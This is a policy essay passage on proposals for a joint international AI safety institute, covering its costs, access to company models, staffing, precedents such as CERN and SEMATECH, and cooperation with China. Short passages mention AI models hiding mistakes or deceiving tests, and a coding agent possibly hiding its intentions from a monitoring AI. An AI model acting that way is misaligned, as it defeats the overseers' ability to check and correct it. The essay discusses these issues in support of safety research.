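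Such an institute could, for example, train 20 versions of a large model to find out what makes it hide its mistakes. No university can afford this experiment, and a company has little reason to use its computing power on it.

Ho and colleagues gave two main reasons for a joint institute. Safety research is a public good, and an institute would let those who benefit pay for it together. Researchers who work in one place also hear about each other's results sooner.

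Because countries disagree about how dangerous AI is, the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups were expected to start the project. Other countries could join later, which would make them more likely to trust and use its results. The institute would publish its safety findings for everyone, but it could give countries a reason to join by licensing commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members.

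Ho and colleagues described the AI Safety Project as one of four possible institutions, but didn't conclude that the world should build it. They doubted that companies would give it enough access, or that it would be worth moving safety experts out of those companies.

### Plans to build frontier models together

Under most of the later proposals, the institute would build models as well as study them. In the version the Future of Life Institute (2024) described, one international facility would carry out all frontier training runs. A separate agency would check that countries used their computing power safely, and only countries that agreed to these checks could import large numbers of AI chips.

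Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, also wants countries and companies to pool their work in one civilian AI project. He wrote in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan that addressed feasibility and fitted the interests of companies and countries.

Two plans from 2025 started to fill in the details:

- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project, increase investment if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last.
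- *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is aimed at what it calls "bridge powers", which would pool their resources to produce frontier models of their own. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power.

The most detailed design for such an institute is *Building CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It estimates that the institute would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. The EU, member countries and private partners would supply most of the money, and the institute could also earn some by licensing technology and renting out computing power. Its first members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

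The institute's programme directors would fund outside teams at universities and companies, as the American defence research agency DARPA does, while in-house teams would handle work that needed secrecy or very close collaboration. A board of member countries would make the final decisions, advised by two independent panels of experts. The institute would study how models work and how to make them reliable, but it would also turn promising approaches into cutting-edge systems, develop applications and work on hardware.

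The price is so high mainly because the institute would develop AI models. CFG describes €30 billion to €35 billion as the cost of a world-class AI developer, and compares it to a third of the EU's seven-year research budget. Similar estimates for an institute that does only safety research are hard to find, but a rough one is possible. A staff of 1,000 at $300,000 to $500,000 each would cost $300 million to $500 million a year. Renting 10,000 H100 chips at the price given in TasteVal would add about $220 million. The total of $520 million to $720 million a year is roughly a twentieth of what CFG's institute would cost, and less than half of what Manifund expects donors to give AI safety in 2026.

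A joint developer would also affect the AI race differently from a research institute. It could merge all the leading companies, which would remove their need to race but require them to give up their separate businesses. Or it could join the market as one more competitor, probably well behind the others. Critics argue that the merger is unrealistic and that the newcomer would do little for safety. A research institute avoids these problems because it doesn't have to build a better model than anyone else.

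Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has praised CERN-style scientific collaboration. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he said at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. But the detailed plan he published that July was for the FINRA-style body, which would review models rather than do research. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the body would also coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no laboratory either.

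### Whether safety research gains from scale

A joint safety institute makes sense only if researchers get more done in one large organisation than in many small ones. In comments on RAISE, an EU project for AI in science, CFG argued that frontier research benefits from concentrating resources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made their breakthroughs by combining huge amounts of computing power with many excellent researchers. Even DeepSeek, the Chinese company known for its efficiency, needed infrastructure worth billions of dollars.

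These are all examples of building capable models, where more computing power usually gives a better result. They are weaker evidence about safety research, much of which consists of finding the right question or noticing a flaw in a test. For example, 10,000 chips won't much help a theorist define "manipulation" precisely enough for a computer to check.

Scale matters most for experiments that small groups can't afford. If an experiment needs 20 training runs at $5 million each, it costs $100 million. An institute that spent $600 million a year could run it and still have most of its budget left. Such experiments may become a larger part of the field as AI takes over routine research and computing becomes the main expense.

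### Whether the work can be divided

The Human Genome Project could divide its work among many centres because everyone knew what the finished product would be. Each centre sequenced its share of the DNA, and the pieces were joined into one genome sequence.

Some safety work can be divided in the same way. A thousand people could attack the same safeguard in 50 languages, repeat important experiments, or test every major model for the same fault. Inventing a test that a model can't recognise as a test is much harder to divide, because nobody knows what the parts are. A hundred people might make no progress until one of them has the right idea.

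An institute would need somebody to choose its main problems, and that person could choose badly. Biologists similarly argued that the Human Genome Project's narrow goal would discourage more creative research. The risk is greater in AI safety, where researchers still disagree about which approaches will work and trying many of them independently is valuable.

Teams within a large institute can keep some independence, as they do at CERN. Two separate teams built the main general-purpose detectors at its Large Hadron Collider, and both found the Higgs boson in 2012. A safety institute could likewise pay two teams to use different methods to study deception and check each other's results. This would give up some of the savings from pooling, but a false claim that a model is safe could do far more harm.

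### Whether companies would open their models

Ho and colleagues thought access to companies' models might be the hardest part. A researcher who can examine a model may also be able to copy its weights, imitate it by training another model on its answers, or learn how the company built it. Companies don't want competitors to get this information, and some of it could help people build dangerous systems.

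The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking something important in a year, whether deliberately or by accident. The chance of at least one leak that year is 0.6% if six people have access and 63% if 1,000 do. The institute could reduce it to about 5% by letting only 50 people handle the most sensitive material, but the other 950 would have to rely on what the 50 told them.

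Many projects don't need the deepest access. Ho and colleagues pointed out that researchers can develop tests and look for weaknesses by sending a model questions, without seeing its weights. Interpretability research does need the weights, but it can often use older models, which companies have less reason to protect. Neither kind of access is enough for research on how the newest models behave during training, which is one of the main reasons for having a joint institute.

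Anthropic and OpenAI let small teams of outside assessors into their offices in 2026, so companies will give some access to people they have approved. But this is weak evidence that they would do the same for hundreds of people from a dozen countries. The institute could avoid needing their access by training its own frontier models, but it would then need a budget closer to CFG's and have to guard dangerous models of its own.

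### Where the staff would come from

A famous institute with plenty of computing power might attract good researchers who would otherwise never have worked on safety. Ho and colleagues counted this among its main benefits.

The institute would also take people from existing groups. McAleese counted 604 active technical researchers in 2025, so an institute with 1,000 technical staff would be larger than the whole field by that count. Suppose it hired 200 people who already worked on safety and 100 who were new to it. If the 200 became 20% more productive, the field would gain the equivalent of 140 researchers, 40 from the higher productivity and 100 from the newcomers. If all 300 had already worked on safety, the gain would be only 60, and many smaller groups might have lost their leaders.

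Losing people to the institute could do the most harm at AI companies. Safety researchers there can see how a model develops and may persuade colleagues to change it before release. If they all left for Geneva, the companies might have nobody who understood the institute's advice. Ho and colleagues suggested joint appointments, letting researchers work at the institute and still advise a company. This could work well for some staff, but people with two employers may have to keep secrets from one of them.

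Pay would also make hiring difficult, because the institute would compete with companies that can offer millions of dollars a year. CFG says hiring restrictions have plagued other European institutions. If the institute paid company salaries, taxpayers might object. If it didn't, it would depend on people who care more about public research than money, as CERN and the universities do.

### What earlier joint projects show

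CERN let countries share a machine that none of them could easily afford alone. They broadly agreed on what they wanted to find out, and discovering a new particle gave nobody a product to sell. Physicists have also been using data from the Large Hadron Collider for more than 15 years, whereas a cluster of AI chips falls behind within a few years, so the institute would have to keep replacing it.

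AI safety has more commercial secrets than particle physics, and its researchers agree less about which questions to study. A shared computing cluster would help with the cost of experiments, but it wouldn't bring researchers closer to agreement.

ITER, the international fusion project, shows how slow a joint project can be. It is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it. If a safety institute took five years to negotiate and build, the models it had planned to study might no longer be in use when it opened.

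A safety institute could move faster than ITER because it could rent chips and offices instead of having to build an enormous and very unusual machine. Ho and colleagues also said it need not be an organisation of governments. A few companies and donors could start one without waiting for a treaty, though it would then have less public authority.

SEMATECH is a closer precedent because its members were competitors. Fourteen American chipmakers and the US government set it up in 1987, when American companies were losing market share to Japanese ones. The Department of Defense paid roughly half of its budget of about $200 million a year. Members worked together on manufacturing methods and equipment they all needed, and continued to compete on the chips themselves.

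In a 1996 study, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip companies. They found that joining reduced members' total research spending by about $300 million a year, about three times what the members were paying into the consortium.

Irwin and Klenow thought the members had stopped repeating each other's work. The same change could be very good for AI safety. Suppose four companies each spend $50 million a year on tests for the same kind of deception, and they replace these with one joint programme that costs $80 million a year and produces better tests. They would save $120 million a year, which they could spend on problems that nobody was studying.

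But a fall in spending could also mean that companies are doing less useful safety research. Suppose each company had been spending its $50 million on faults found only in its own models. The companies join the institute, decide that safety is now the institute's job, and cut their own teams. Spending again falls by $120 million, but this time faults go unnoticed. A chipmaker that cut useful research would soon see more defective chips, but an AI company might not notice the difference until one of its models caused serious harm.

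It isn't possible to distinguish these two cases from spending figures alone. An institute would have to track which problems its members had stopped working on and whether anyone else had taken them over. It could also require members to maintain their own safety budgets, though a company might meet the requirement by relabelling ordinary product work as safety research.

SEMATECH's success at reducing duplication may also matter less for the most neglected safety problems. Chipmakers were already spending heavily on manufacturing research because it was profitable, so they had a lot of duplicated work to cut. If four companies spend almost nothing on a rare but catastrophic risk, sharing the work saves almost nothing. The institute would have to make them spend more, and SEMATECH's success isn't evidence that a consortium can do that.

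Some critics think more research is the wrong priority. They argue that companies ignore known dangers because nobody forces them to act, so governments should first agree on red lines and set up a body to inspect compliance. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* argues that research on AI's risks should come before regulation. Both may be partly right. Governments can ban obviously dangerous uses without knowing how to align a very capable model, but they can't enforce a rule against deceptive models if no test can reliably detect deception.

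### Growing from smaller centres

Governments and donors could also link smaller centres and let them grow into a larger institute. Big science projects have started both from the top down and from smaller groups joining together. In the Manhattan Project, the American government chose the goal and assembled the people. Large telescopes more often begin when astronomers who can't afford the instrument they need pool their money and ask governments for the rest.

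A bottom-up programme in AI safety might begin with one narrow problem. Suppose a company argues that its coding agent is safe because a second AI system monitors it. This argument depends on the assumption that the agent can't hide its intentions from the monitor. One of the company's engineers could supply the system, a mathematician could work out when an agent could hide its intentions, and a regulator could say how much evidence would be enough. If the project went well, they could share their tools with teams working on other assumptions. Several teams might later need a shared computing cluster and permanent engineers.

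Spreading research across several centres doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which theory of AI safety is right. If one centre fails, the others can continue. Researchers can stay in their universities or companies, and they can start next month instead of waiting for governments to agree on a site and a budget.

The network would still need some central services. If five centres each negotiated access with four companies, they would need 20 agreements. A shared office could negotiate four agreements for all of them. It could also run the cluster and keep a public list of problems that nobody had taken on.

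The main weakness of a loose network is that it may never grow large enough to run the expensive experiments. Scientists are also more likely to study what their own discipline rewards than what would make AI safer. In 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI" spread across several places to help academics use AI in their research. Science|Business (2024) reported criticism that the plan was too narrow and too spread out, and had no concrete budget.

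Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen, and his colleague Morten Irgens want a single European research centre. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they warn against diluting the CERN idea or using the name for something else. They are right that calling a set of separate grants a "CERN" doesn't create a shared laboratory. But their aim is to restore Europe's technological independence, which is a stronger reason for a single European site than AI safety is.

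A large central institute also needs the support of the groups whose funding it might take. In the 1990s, prominent physicists outside particle physics told Congress that the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, would take money from more useful research. Congress cancelled the project in 1993, after construction had begun. Small AI safety groups could oppose a central institute for the same reason. They would have less reason to object if the institute grew out of their own projects and they helped run it.

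### Cooperation between rival countries

An international institute would have to decide whether to admit China. In April 2026, Hassabis called for more international cooperation on safety but said it was "very hard with geopolitics as it is today", according to Fortune (2026). Researchers already cooperate more easily than governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, including papers on AI safety.

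Rivals have also shared safety technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Bucknall and colleagues examined which parts of technical AI safety could follow this example. They considered the risks that joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give someone a chance to sabotage the project. They relied on expert judgment and did not measure the benefits of cooperation.

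| Area | Example | How hard it is for rivals to share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Less hard |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Less hard |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared research cluster | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Harder |

Countries could fairly safely work together on a method for confirming how much computing power a training run used. It would let one country check another's claim without teaching either how to train a better model. However, inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a country could hide a weakness in the method that would let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods openly and paying people who find flaws.

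Sharing techniques for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities is much less safe. Testers need these techniques because a model may be able to do more than it shows in ordinary conversation. But if American testers found a way of prompting a model that doubled its success at designing cyberattacks, and shared it with Chinese testers, China could use it to make its own models better at attacking. Even a good scoring system could help developers make models more dangerous, because they would know when they were making progress.

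Some evaluations are less sensitive. Rivals could work together on tests for false or biased answers, or on the basic science of what makes a test reliable.

These findings are a problem for an institute that included both China and the United States, because its main attractions would be a shared cluster and tests of frontier models. A hostile member could use the cluster to develop harmful systems or plant weaknesses in its software. But Bucknall and colleagues think members would be more likely to notice if a rival made a major advance on a shared system. Members could also use the cluster to test ways of checking how people use computing power.

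One solution is different levels of membership. The United States and its allies could share models and sensitive tests in one institute, and work with China on verification and common definitions of incidents in a separate programme. CFG also suggests tiered membership, which would let more countries join its proposed institute later without giving all of them access to sensitive technology.

The programme with China could matter even if it never grew into an institute. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" (reported in Axios' *First look*, 2026). Neither country is likely to slow down if it can't tell whether the other is cheating, so they would first need reliable ways to check each other's data centres.
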